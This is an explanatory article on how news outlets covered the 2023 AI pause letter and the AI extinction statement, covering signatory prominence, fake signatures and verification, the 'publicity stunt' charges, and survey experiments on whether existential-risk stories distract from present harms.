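# News Coverage of the 2023 AI Pause Letter and the AI Extinction Statement

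## The two documents and the first news reports

In spring 2023, two nonprofit organisations published warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) and gathered signatures for them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works on catastrophic risks from technology, published the pause letter, an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It was dated 22 March and became public on 28 March. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), based in San Francisco, published the extinction statement, a single sentence titled "Statement on AI Risk". News organisations in many countries covered both, and the coverage itself soon became a subject of dispute. Some names on the pause letter were false, critics called both documents publicity stunts, and several signatories and cited researchers complained about how their views were presented.

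### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had released GPT-4, a more capable language model, two weeks before the letter appeared. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs would not agree quickly, FLI wrote, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium."

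FLI wrote that it was asking for a step back from the race to train ever larger models, not a pause on AI development in general. Labs and outside experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The body of the letter is about 590 words long, and a good part of it is a list of policies: a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

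FLI expressed most of its alarm in four questions. It asked whether to let machines flood people's information channels with "propaganda and untruth", whether to automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The first two questions concern harms that were already visible or easy to imagine in 2023. The other two concern existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Reporters could write accurate but quite different stories depending on which pair they focused on.

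The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not define "more powerful" in the letter. Three days after the launch, it proposed the amount of computation in a training run as a rough measure in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). According to the same page, FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and with the heads of several AI-focused organisations. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, shared a Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. Russell, of Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook. By FLI's account, the other signatories had no part in the writing and learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign, so Elon Musk, whose name soon became attached to the letter, only signed it.

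FLI had circulated the text under embargo, which let journalists read it early but not publish until a set time. Somebody shared it on social media too soon, and false names got onto the list of signatories before FLI was ready to publish widely.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..." In a four-sentence preamble above it, CAIS wrote that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were already discussing many "important and urgent risks from AI", but that people still found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. CAIS wanted to open up that discussion and let those who took such risks seriously see how many others did.

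David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, came up with the idea of a single-sentence statement, which he thought would draw broader agreement than a long letter. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the statement, and that for most of his time in the field, extinction from AI had been taboo and researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. That background helps explain the preamble. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a launch-day post on the forum LessWrong, similarly states that the organisers hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can respectably voice.

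Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, gave two reasons for leaving policy out of the sentence. He told the New York Times that CAIS had chosen not to attach "a very large menu" of possible interventions because such a menu "dilutes the message" (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). Experts who disagreed about particular dangers or remedies could still sign. He also told Fortune magazine that in a longer text "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). Roose wrote that CAIS first showed the sentence to a few prominent researchers and that it then reached the big labs, where some employees signed.

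### How the two differed

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety |
| Length | About 590 words, plus notes | 22 words, plus a preamble of about 80 |
| Demand | At least six months without training systems beyond GPT-4, by government moratorium if necessary | That the world treat extinction from AI as "a global priority" |
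| Signatories at launch | More than 1,000 | More than 350 |
| Kind of signatories | Academics, technology founders, authors, heads of some smaller AI companies | AI researchers, executives of the leading labs, scholars in law, climate and other fields |
| Chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None | All three |

The last row drew the most comment in May. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran the companies that a pause would have stopped, signed only the second document. So did Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and had left Google that spring to speak freely. Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed only the pause letter. Bengio and Russell signed both, as did Emad Mostaque, the chief executive of Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Some DeepMind research staff had also signed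 the pause letter, though Hassabis had not.

Altman said he objected to the pause letter because it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also complained in April that an early version had wrongly described OpenAI as already training GPT-5. Meyer observed that the 22-word extinction statement hardly has more nuance. However, the statement does not call for a pause, so Altman's objection did not apply to it.

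### March: Musk first

TIME published one of the earliest stories, Perrigo's *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (2023). It is timestamped 04:01 UTC on 29 March, when it was still the evening of 28 March in California. In New York it was one minute past midnight, which suggests that an embargo had just ended.

Many of the stories that followed led with Musk. Reuters' *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023) opens with him and "a group of artificial intelligence experts and industry executives". Fortune's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) opens with Musk and Wozniak. The New York Times' *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I* (2023) names only one signatory, Musk, in its first paragraph, and later mentions Wozniak, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and Rachel Bronson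 of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Other newsrooms opened with the experts as a group but still named Musk before any researcher. The BBC's *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training*, for example, mentions "key figures in artificial intelligence" first, then Musk, then Wozniak and some DeepMind researchers.

FLI ranked its signatories differently, at least by 5 May, when it made a PDF of the letter. The PDF lists Bengio first, then Russell, then Bart Selman, a past president of the field's main scholarly society, and then Musk. Journalists had good reasons to mention Musk early: he had co-founded OpenAI, given it money and fallen out with it, as Kahn explained to his readers. But the focus on him meant that other signatories were overlooked. Bengio, a Turing Award winner whom FLI had consulted on the text, is missing from two early versions of the New York Times story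 and from two versions of The Guardian's *Elon Musk joins call for pause in creation of giant AI* (2023). Both stories name Wozniak, a founder of Apple, and The Guardian's also names Musk and Mostaque.

Wired magazine was an exception. Its story, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, names Bengio first and Musk fourth, after the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Wired also interviewed signatories with mixed feelings. One of them, Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, had signed without agreeing with everything in the letter and was not personally worried about existential dangers.

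Reported counts of signatories varied, mostly because the list was still growing. Wired wrote of "hundreds", while Reuters, the Guardian and the New York Times wrote of more than 1,000. Kahn and Bloomberg's *Pause AI systems, they are a risk to society* both gave more than 1,100. By Friday 31 March the total had passed 1,800, and FLI's PDF of 5 May has 27,565. The Guardian's description of the signatories was a worse problem than its count. About four hours after publication, its editors put "more than 1,000 artificial intelligence experts" under the headline, although the story itself had "experts, researchers and backers" and Wozniak, who signed, is not an AI expert.

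Whether readers saw criticism of the letter depended partly on which report, and which version of it, they happened to read. Kahn's story included no critics at first. Later the same day he added Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, who called the moratorium "a terrible idea", and two academics, Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan, who thought the letter encouraged exaggeration of what AI systems can do. Reuters published more than one version. One quoted James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, who liked the idea of a pause but called Musk's signature "deeply hypocritical" given Tesla's record on self-driving software. Another, on the Utah news site KSL, quoted Johanna Björklund, a Swedish AI researcher, who said such statements "are meant to raise hype". The early New York Times versions included no critics, and their only interviewee was Gary Marcus, an academic who had signed the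 letter. The critics quoted in the Guardian were attacking the British government's new AI policy, which came out that day, rather than the letter.

The letter was too long to fit in a news story, so each newsroom chose which parts to report. Kahn discussed it at length and pointed out that FLI had not explained how to measure a model's power or how to verify a pause. The New York Times, the Guardian and Wired all quoted the call for a government moratorium. Reuters left it out of both versions of its story, which is a serious omission because it reduced a demand backed by state power to an appeal to companies. Only the Guardian quoted FLI's assurance that it was not asking for a general halt, though Kahn paraphrased it. The South African outlet Daily Maverick reprinted the full letter as *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023).

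These first reports contained two factual errors. Wired, working from an early draft, quoted the letter as covering "the currently-being-trained GPT-5", a mistaken phrase that FLI had written and then dropped from the final text. OpenAI told the magazine that it was not training GPT-5. Wired added a note that evening about an error in the draft, but the archived copy of the story still has the phrase. Reuters, citing a European Union register, described the Musk Foundation as FLI's primary funder. It later corrected that point in a story of 31 March, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, to say that the foundation was a major donor, not the primary one.

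### May: the executives first

The extinction statement was much easier to report in full. Roose printed the whole sentence in his second paragraph, and Meyer told readers that his quotation was "not a sample quote but the whole thing". Most readers did not see the preamble, however. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), from the German international broadcaster DW, quotes most of it, but Roose and Meyer left it out. The omission matters most in Meyer's piece, because he then faulted the statement for drawing attention away from immediate harms such as propaganda and bias. The preamble mentions other risks only once, in general terms, so it does not answer that criticism, but his readers could have used it to test the criticism.

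In coverage of the extinction statement, lab executives had the prominence that Musk and Wozniak had in March. Roose began with "a group of industry leaders" warning about the technology they were building, and named Altman, Hassabis and Amodei before Hinton and Bengio. Meyer listed Altman first. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had put the scientists first. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) has "Top AI Scientists" in the headline and Hinton and Bengio at the start of the first sentence. DW kept CAIS's order in the body of its story but featured the executives in its headline.

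That choice is easier to defend than the one in March, because the chief executives' signatures were new. Roose pointed out how odd it was that people racing to build a technology were also asking for tighter rules on it. Emphasizing the signatures invited readers to wonder about the executives' motives, as some journalists did on the first day. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) also noted that the March letter had no executives from the major companies behind it and went significantly further.

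Roose counted more than 350 signatories and described them as "executives, researchers and engineers working in A.I.," but the list also included people from other fields. Meyer found the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and the environmentalist Bill McKibben on it, and DW found a former president of Estonia and the singer Grimes.

Critics had less space than in the fuller March stories. Roose gave the doubters a short paragraph and named none of them. Meyer quoted Bender again and added doubts of his own. DW quoted no critics, but it reported that Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed. It also complained that the sentence did not specify what the risks were, how severe they were or who should deal with them. DW was right about who should act but wrong about severity, since the sentence names extinction and puts it beside nuclear war.

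### October 2025: the scientists first

FLI tried again in October 2025 with a Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that could outthink people at nearly every cognitive task. It asked for a ban on developing such systems until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The statement has since received 134,015 signatures, according to FLI's website. *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, an article on the specialist news site The Decoder, opened with the number of signatories and the demand, then named Hinton and Bengio. The next paragraph listed Wozniak, Richard Branson, Susan Rice, Prince Harry and Meghan as evidence that support went beyond academia. The article also quoted Prince Harry but did not mention Musk. A general newspaper may well have chosen another order, since its readers are less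 likely to know who Hinton is.

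## False signatures on the pause letter

Several people listed on the pause letter had not signed it, though reporters assumed that they had. In the last days of March 2023, unknown people signed as Sam Altman, Bill Gates, the rapper Ja Rule, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun of Meta, and FLI's web page displayed those names alongside the real ones.

### The order of events

*"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, by Brandon Gorrell in the online publication Pirate Wires, gives the fullest account. Gorrell wrote that the names of Altman and Gates were at the top of the list while the letter was still under embargo. Altman's name was more surprising because it made him seem to be asking his own company to stop training the rumoured GPT-5.

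Gorrell emailed FLI that night. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's vice-president and board secretary, replied that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its checks once it learned of them. Then the embargo ended, the letter spread on Twitter, and Altman's name appeared again. The next day "Ja Rule" seemed to be at the top of the list.

Gorrell's article is undated, but he counted just over 1,100 signatories, the total on 29 March. That would put his email on the night of 28 March. A Bloomberg story that the insurance trade site Carrier Management (2023) republished fits this timing, since it reports that Altman's name was on the list on "Tuesday night", 28 March. Bloomberg's reporters could have seen his name either of the two times it appeared, because the embargo seems to have ended at about midnight in New York. An OpenAI spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told them that Altman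 had not signed. FLI told Reuters the same, according to a Reuters story carried by the Indian news site ThePrint.

The false entries for Xi and LeCun are harder to date. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, published later that week on the magazine's technology site Motherboard, mentions both along with Altman, but says only that their names were on the letter when it "started out".

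FLI then stopped displaying new names but kept collecting them. In a notice that Gorrell copied from the letter's page, FLI attributed this to "high demand" and said its vetting needed to catch up. The notice did not mention false names.

Few readers probably believed that Xi or Ja Rule had signed. The false signatures of LeCun, Gates and Altman were plausible, and they did more damage because they misrepresented the men's views. LeCun said on Twitter that he did not support the letter. Gates said in early April that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem. Altman also had objections.

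### How the checks failed

FLI invited the public to sign through a form on the letter's page. At first, it seems, the page could display a name before anyone had confirmed who had entered it. Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) shared the letter's text in *FLI open letter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many members worry about catastrophic risks. In the comments on the morning of 29 March, one reader regretted that the signatures were unverified but noticed that the form now had email validation. Another wondered whether FLI had been unprepared when the embargo was broken.

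This kind of email check stops some pranks, but it only proves that the person signing can open an inbox. Somebody with a free email account could still sign as Bill Gates unless a person at FLI looked at the address or contacted Gates. FLI then added human review. A spokesperson for the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit whose director had signed, told Bloomberg that new signatures now needed this review before they were posted. Because human review is slow and thousands of people were trying to sign, a backlog was inevitable.

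Neither Gorrell nor FLI made clear how the false names got to the top of the list, where FLI put its most prominent signatories. Either the form placed new entries there automatically, or somebody at FLI saw a famous name and moved it up without checking, which would be a much worse mistake.

In its FAQs of 31 March, the Future of Life Institute blamed the early sharing of the letter and the people who had "maliciously" added names before the planned launch. This is a fair explanation of how Altman and Gates first got onto the list, but it doesn't explain the "Ja Rule" signature or why Altman's name came back after the launch, when FLI had already told a journalist that its checks were tighter. FLI should also have expected the link to get out when it sent the letter to newsrooms in advance, and the leak only mattered because the form was already open and unguarded.

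### What FLI vouched for

Some readers may not have realised that FLI vouched only for the names at the top of the list. Aguirre told Bloomberg that FLI had independently verified "all of the top signatories", but that doing the same for the whole list "exceeds our capacity". The notice on the letter's page covered only the signatures "near the top", and in the FAQs FLI promised that the names at the top were genuine. FLI did not say how many names counted as the top.

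Vice made a stronger claim, reporting that FLI had confirmed that all signatories were "independently verified through direct communication". This is very unlikely to be right as written, because the same story puts the number of signatories at more than 30,000, and FLI could not have contacted that many people in a few days. Most likely, a qualifier was dropped. The sentence follows a list of notable signatories, so "all" may have meant only the people just named. Speaking to Bloomberg, the Center for Humane Technology's spokesperson used very similar words, but only about "high-profile" signatories. Vice then wrote that false names had appeared "despite this verification process", although most of the process seems to have taken place after they appeared.

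### How reporters tested the names

Several journalists checked the list of signatories. Gorrell asked FLI about the two names that looked wrong. He also reported that Krystal Hu of Reuters had confirmed that Musk and Emad Mostaque had signed, though he did not say how. He relied on Max Tegmark, FLI's president, to confirm the signatures of Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Tegmark's word is weaker evidence because the reliability of FLI's list was in doubt.

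Bloomberg asked OpenAI about Altman, cited a statement from Bengio's research institute, Mila, and quoted Mostaque saying that he had signed. Checking with the people listed or their organizations is better than relying on FLI, and for a few dozen famous names it takes perhaps a day of calls and emails. FLI's word was enough in one case, when it told Reuters that Altman had not signed, because FLI had nothing to gain by denying that it had such a valuable signature.

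### How the story changed in the telling

Gorrell wrote almost entirely about the signatures. He made fun of the affair and quoted unnamed people in AI who were "shocked" by some of the names and "didn't trust any of it". But he also gave the sequence of events, printed FLI's reply and reported which famous signatures had been verified. His article gets the letter's title slightly wrong, but it is the most useful of the three main accounts for learning what happened.

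Vice included the false signatures in a longer case against the letter, but mostly criticized it for AI hype and neglect of present harms. It identified the victims and reported that FLI had cleaned up the list, but omitted the detail most damaging to FLI, that Altman's name had been posted twice.

The Guardian returned to the subject at the end of the week. The South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily summarised its report in *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*. According to the summary, the false names included Xi and LeCun, and the probable cause was that FLI had not checked identities properly before releasing the letter. That explanation is sound. The summary omits Altman and Gates, the two names that FLI had admitted were fake, and says that the letter became public on 22 March, which was only the date printed on it.

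Another retelling, Republic World's *Letter signed by Elon Musk & others demanding pause on AI research* (2023), contains a more serious mistake. The Indian news outlet says that several people withdrew their support after learning that signatures might not be authentic. Vice had reported that signatories "walked back their positions" and that some names were fake, but not that one led to the other. The genuine signatories who qualified their support, such as Mostaque and Gary Marcus, did so because they disagreed with parts of the letter.

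### How many people signed?

Reports from the same week put the total at 1,100, 1,800 and 30,000, and later figures do not form a neat series either.

| Total | Date | Where it appears | What it probably counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,100 | 29 March 2023 | Kahn; Gorrell | Names on display |
| More than 1,800 | 31 March 2023 | Reuters | Names on display |
| More than 30,000 | Same week | Vice | Forms that people had submitted, most of them unchecked |
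| 27,565 | 5 May 2023 | FLI's PDF of the letter | Signatures FLI had accepted by then |
| 33,705 | 23 February 2026 | Saved copy of the letter's page | FLI's public counter |
| 31,810 | August 2026 | The letter's page | FLI's public counter |

The pause in displaying names may explain the gap between 1,800 and 30,000 signatures, the one most likely to make a reader suspect that somebody invented a number. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was still accepting signatures that it did not show, so the number of people who had filled in the form could be much larger than the number listed. FLI's FAQs support this explanation. They claim more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors among the signatories, or over 3,300 people in those two groups alone. Unless FLI updated these figures after 31 March, it must have been counting more people than the 1,800 on the list. The FAQs'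 figure of 1,800 chief executives is easy to confuse with the total of 1,800 listed signatories, which has the same date.

If Vice's 30,000 did refer to submitted forms, the lower total five weeks later also makes sense, since checking would have removed duplicates and jokes. Later commentary also gives a figure of more than 50,000, without a source. FLI's counter was still far below that in 2026, so the figure is either another count of raw submissions or a mistake. On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) used the safer phrase "more than 30,000 individuals" in *The Pause Letter*.

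Most recently, the Future of Life Institute's page for the letter showed 1,895 fewer signatures in August 2026 than in a saved copy from that February. The page gives an address for people who think their signature was "added in error", and corrections may account for some of the drop. A bulk clean-up or a change in the counter could also have caused it. The institute's index, *FLI Open Letters*, also shows the lower figure.

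A reporter could have avoided most of this confusion by writing "FLI's page listed 1,800 names on Friday" instead of "1,800 people have signed".

### What the false names prove

Some of the names were false, as FLI admitted, but the total is unknown. Journalists identified five, all of them famous, and a false entry for an obscure lecturer would have been much harder to notice.

The evidence also supports the charge that FLI checked signatures badly, at least at the start. It displayed names before confirming them, and it let Altman's name back onto the page after removing it. In its defence, FLI took down the first two fakes quickly, admitted to "verification challenges" within three days and told Bloomberg how little of the list it could vouch for.

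The evidence indicates that the letter's expert support was real, although the false signatures may have led some readers to conclude otherwise. Mila, Bengio's institute, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer* (2023), and he defended the pause at a press conference on 29 March. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), explained on BBC radio why he had signed, according to CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Neither confirmation depends on FLI's list, so removing the five impersonated names does not affect this support.

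The list's many lesser-known signatories deserve less confidence. Anyone could fill in the form, so even if all 30,000 names are genuine, the total is weak evidence of what AI researchers thought. For journalists who wanted to show expert support, a dozen confirmed names were better evidence than the total.

### How CAIS checked its signatories

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the extinction statement two months later. In its press release, it said that it had verified signatories through email confirmation or personal contact. Its sign-up form, as it stood in 2024, asked for a work email address, a job title and an affiliation. CAIS told people there that they would get a verification email and that their names might not appear right away. A work address is a much better test than a free account, because an impostor would need access to the employer's email system.

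According to someone who helped with the checks, CAIS had built the email system before the launch. Its staff still found some possibly fake submissions, from addresses they could not match to the person, and held these back for a closer look. They also published only the names of people above a certain level of standing, which kept the list short enough to check by hand.

This caution delayed the listing of some signatures. Within a day or so of the launch, one supporter complained that people he had persuaded to sign were not appearing on the list, and that the delay made the organisers look untrustworthy. CAIS had chosen the less harmful problem, because it could add a missing name the next day but could not remove a false one from screenshots people had already taken.

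Nobody seems to have reported a false name on the extinction statement. That does not prove every signature was genuine, but journalists had good reason to check after the false signatures in March. Two of the people impersonated on the pause letter, Altman and Gates, did sign the extinction statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's list.

The Future of Life Institute's checks now resemble those of CAIS. The institute says on the signatory page for another of its letters that every published name goes through email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. It labels people "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have publicly said they signed.

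## The charge that the letters were publicity stunts

The genuine signatures also aroused suspicion, and within days of each launch critics were calling the documents hype, PR or a stunt. Reporters often combined four different charges: that the warnings advertised the companies' products, that Elon Musk wanted to slow a rival, that executives wanted rules that suited them, and that the letters drew attention away from present harms. A reader could accept any one of these charges and reject the others, because they concern different people and rest on different evidence.

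Not every critic who used the word "stunt" accused the signatories of bad faith. In *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, the economist Tyler Cowen suggested in June 2023 that the extinction statement was a publicity stunt that might backfire, but he granted the signatories "apparent sincerity". He thought they had campaigned badly, because talk of extinction would hand the subject to national security officials, who would want the United States to build AI faster, and because the signatories had made no recommendations.

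### Warnings as advertising

Writing about Sam Altman in March 2023, the columnist Brian Merchant argued that an AI system that could end civilisation must be very powerful, and that customers and investors pay for power. He wrote that "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". His newspaper, the Los Angeles Times, quoted him again two months later in *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). The story's web address contains the question "is it a marketing ploy", but the archived headline does not.

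Critics who called the pause letter hype were mostly objecting to its accuracy and effects, not accusing it of being an advertisement. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, tweeted that it was "dripping with #Aihype". Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face told Vice that it directed attention to the "hypothetical powers and harms" of language models. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, feared that exaggeration would lead companies to lock down their models, making security risks harder to address. A charge of advertising would make little sense, because FLI had no product to sell, nobody from OpenAI had signed, and the letter asked the labs not to train their next models.

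The charge fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter, since the heads of three leading labs signed the statement. Bender told Vice (*AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'*) that the statement looked like "a media stunt" which "paints their tech as way more powerful and effective than it is". Matteo Wong (2023), in The Atlantic's *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR* (also known as "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy"), called the assumption behind the statement "a tacit advertisement". He added that executives who beg for regulation can later deflect blame for what their products do.

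All this shows that the executives could gain from the warning, but not that they signed for that reason, and many other signatories had no product to sell. Vice wrote that the statement came from "the exact same people who are financially benefiting" from AI, which was untrue of Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, and of Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. Wong was more careful, reporting that Bengio and some others did seem to believe what they had signed.

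Coverage that put the executives first, as Roose's did, made the charge look stronger than it was. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* attributed the statement to Big Tech in its headline, although the story credited a nonprofit. PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* was the most mocking headline, but its writer told readers that the top two signatories were Hinton and Bengio.

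Leaders of the largest technology companies mostly played down fears of AI, though they should have encouraged them if talk of extinction sold the technology. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for training large models, told the New Yorker that November that he had never worried about the technology. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and Mark Zuckerberg had called it "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was an exception and signed the extinction statement. A younger company such as OpenAI may also have had more to gain from seeming powerful than Nvidia did.

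Altman's own record is ambiguous. He wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, when OpenAI had grown far larger, he was saying he did not think everyone would go extinct. He may have changed his mind or found the warning less useful.

Krueger, who had the idea for the statement, also told the Canadian committee that the "corporate PR stunt" story was "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades. That history shows that the companies didn't invent the concerns, but a company can still use an old and sincere concern to promote itself. Krueger acknowledged that executives "maybe sometimes" exaggerate to hype their products.

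Bender asked Wong why the executives were still building AI if they thought it was so dangerous. Cowen thought they could legitimately answer that somebody less responsible would take over if they left, but he doubted that the public would accept this. An interviewer for the Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that veterans of the atomic bomb project had founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists to warn about their own invention. The parallel fits Hinton better than Altman, who was still running a lab.

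### Musk and his rival

The suspicion about Musk applies only to the pause letter. According to Vice, he had given FLI $10 million in 2015. He was also starting a competitor to OpenAI. His company xAI was incorporated on 9 March 2023, according to a Nevada filing, 19 days before the letter became public. Reporters learned of the filing only in April, and Musk announced the company in July, so journalists covering the letter's release could not have reported it.

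A pause would have suited a newcomer like xAI, which could have spent the six months catching up with GPT-4 while OpenAI waited. The same was true of Emad Mostaque's company, Stability AI, which also competed with OpenAI.

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Reuters that he found the accusation "quite hilarious" and that the campaign was "not about one company". His denial proves little by itself, since he had a strong motive to make it. However, Musk only signed the letter, and the donation is weak evidence of a plot against OpenAI because he helped to found OpenAI in the same year. Reporters could reasonably mention Musk's interests, but they would have needed much more evidence to present the whole letter as his scheme.

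Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted the technology journalist Natasha Lomas, who observed that the extinction statement in May did not ask for a pause, which might have frozen OpenAI's lead. Some critics therefore distrusted the pause letter because it would hurt OpenAI, while others distrusted the extinction statement for sparing the company, and they could both be right only about different signatories.

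### Rules that suited the executives

The charge of regulatory capture has better evidence, at least against Altman. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate panel that government intervention would be "critical" to reduce the risks of increasingly powerful models. Days later, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if its new AI law was too strict. After a backlash, he tweeted that the company had "no plans to leave". Wong reported both the threat and the retreat. Vice reported only the threat, but explained that the draft law would have required summaries of the copyrighted material in training data, which could have exposed OpenAI to competition and lawsuits.

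Bender concluded that sensible regulation was threatening OpenAI's business model. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, went further and told Wong that the calls for a new AI agency were "an attempt at regulatory sabotage", because the companies would shape and weaken any agency that was created. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company's mission required work on "both current and longer-term risks".

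A more charitable reading of Altman's conduct is that he sincerely feared future systems and thought current ones fairly safe, so he wanted strict rules for the former and light rules for the latter. A company selling current systems would want the same rules, which makes sincere fear and commercial interest difficult to tell apart. Later events somewhat support the critics. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety duties on developers of the most powerful models, the kind that supposedly worried these companies.

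Some of the other evidence was thin. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz noted that CAIS's funding was opaque and speculated about a link to the executives' calls for regulation, and the Los Angeles Times reported that CAIS had not immediately answered a question about its funders. Nobody in that story had evidence of a link. Wong compared the executives to Zuckerberg and to the cryptocurrency fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, who had both told Congress that they would welcome rules. The comparison justifies suspicion, but it doesn't prove anything about the people who signed in 2023. The extinction statement proposed no rules that anyone could have turned to their advantage, and the pause letter asked for audits and legal liability, which the labs had no obvious reason to want.

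### The distraction claim

Critics of both documents also argued that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. Bender told Vice that these harms include polluted information, biases that AI reproduces at scale, exploitative labour and the theft of creative work. Luccioni thought the extinction statement would let companies "control the narrative" and avoid questions about consent and the legality of their systems. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, told Wong that harms to marginalised people are easier to ignore than a collapse that would also hurt the privileged.

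Vice quoted Luccioni's objection that the statement put AI "on the same level as climate change and pandemics" without noting that the statement mentions nuclear war, not climate change. Vice's own summary, that AI is as likely to cause extinction as pandemics and nuclear war, was also wrong. CAIS had called for making AI extinction risk a global priority alongside those two, without comparing how likely they were.

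On Twitter, Dan Hendrycks of CAIS replied that societies can manage several risks at once. Tegmark made a similar point about the pause letter, telling Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. CAIS's own list of eight AI risks, which the Los Angeles Times described, included personalised disinformation. But the critics were claiming that one worry would crowd out the other in practice, not that people were incapable of holding both. Researchers can test that claim.

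#### What readers do

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim on readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They assigned people to read five headlines with short lead texts about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

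Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter. In the first and third experiments, existential-risk headlines raised participants' ratings of how capable AI was of causing existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

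One result gave the critics some support. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Hoes and Gilardi ran a larger third experiment, partly to check the earlier findings, and it showed a small difference in the opposite direction, well within the range of chance. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the evidence. Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

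The experiments also measured the effects of a brief exposure, and participants didn't have to give anything up to read five headlines. An editor with one free reporter has to choose between a story about extinction and a story about biased hiring software, and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. An experiment on readers can't show how editors and committees make these choices. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

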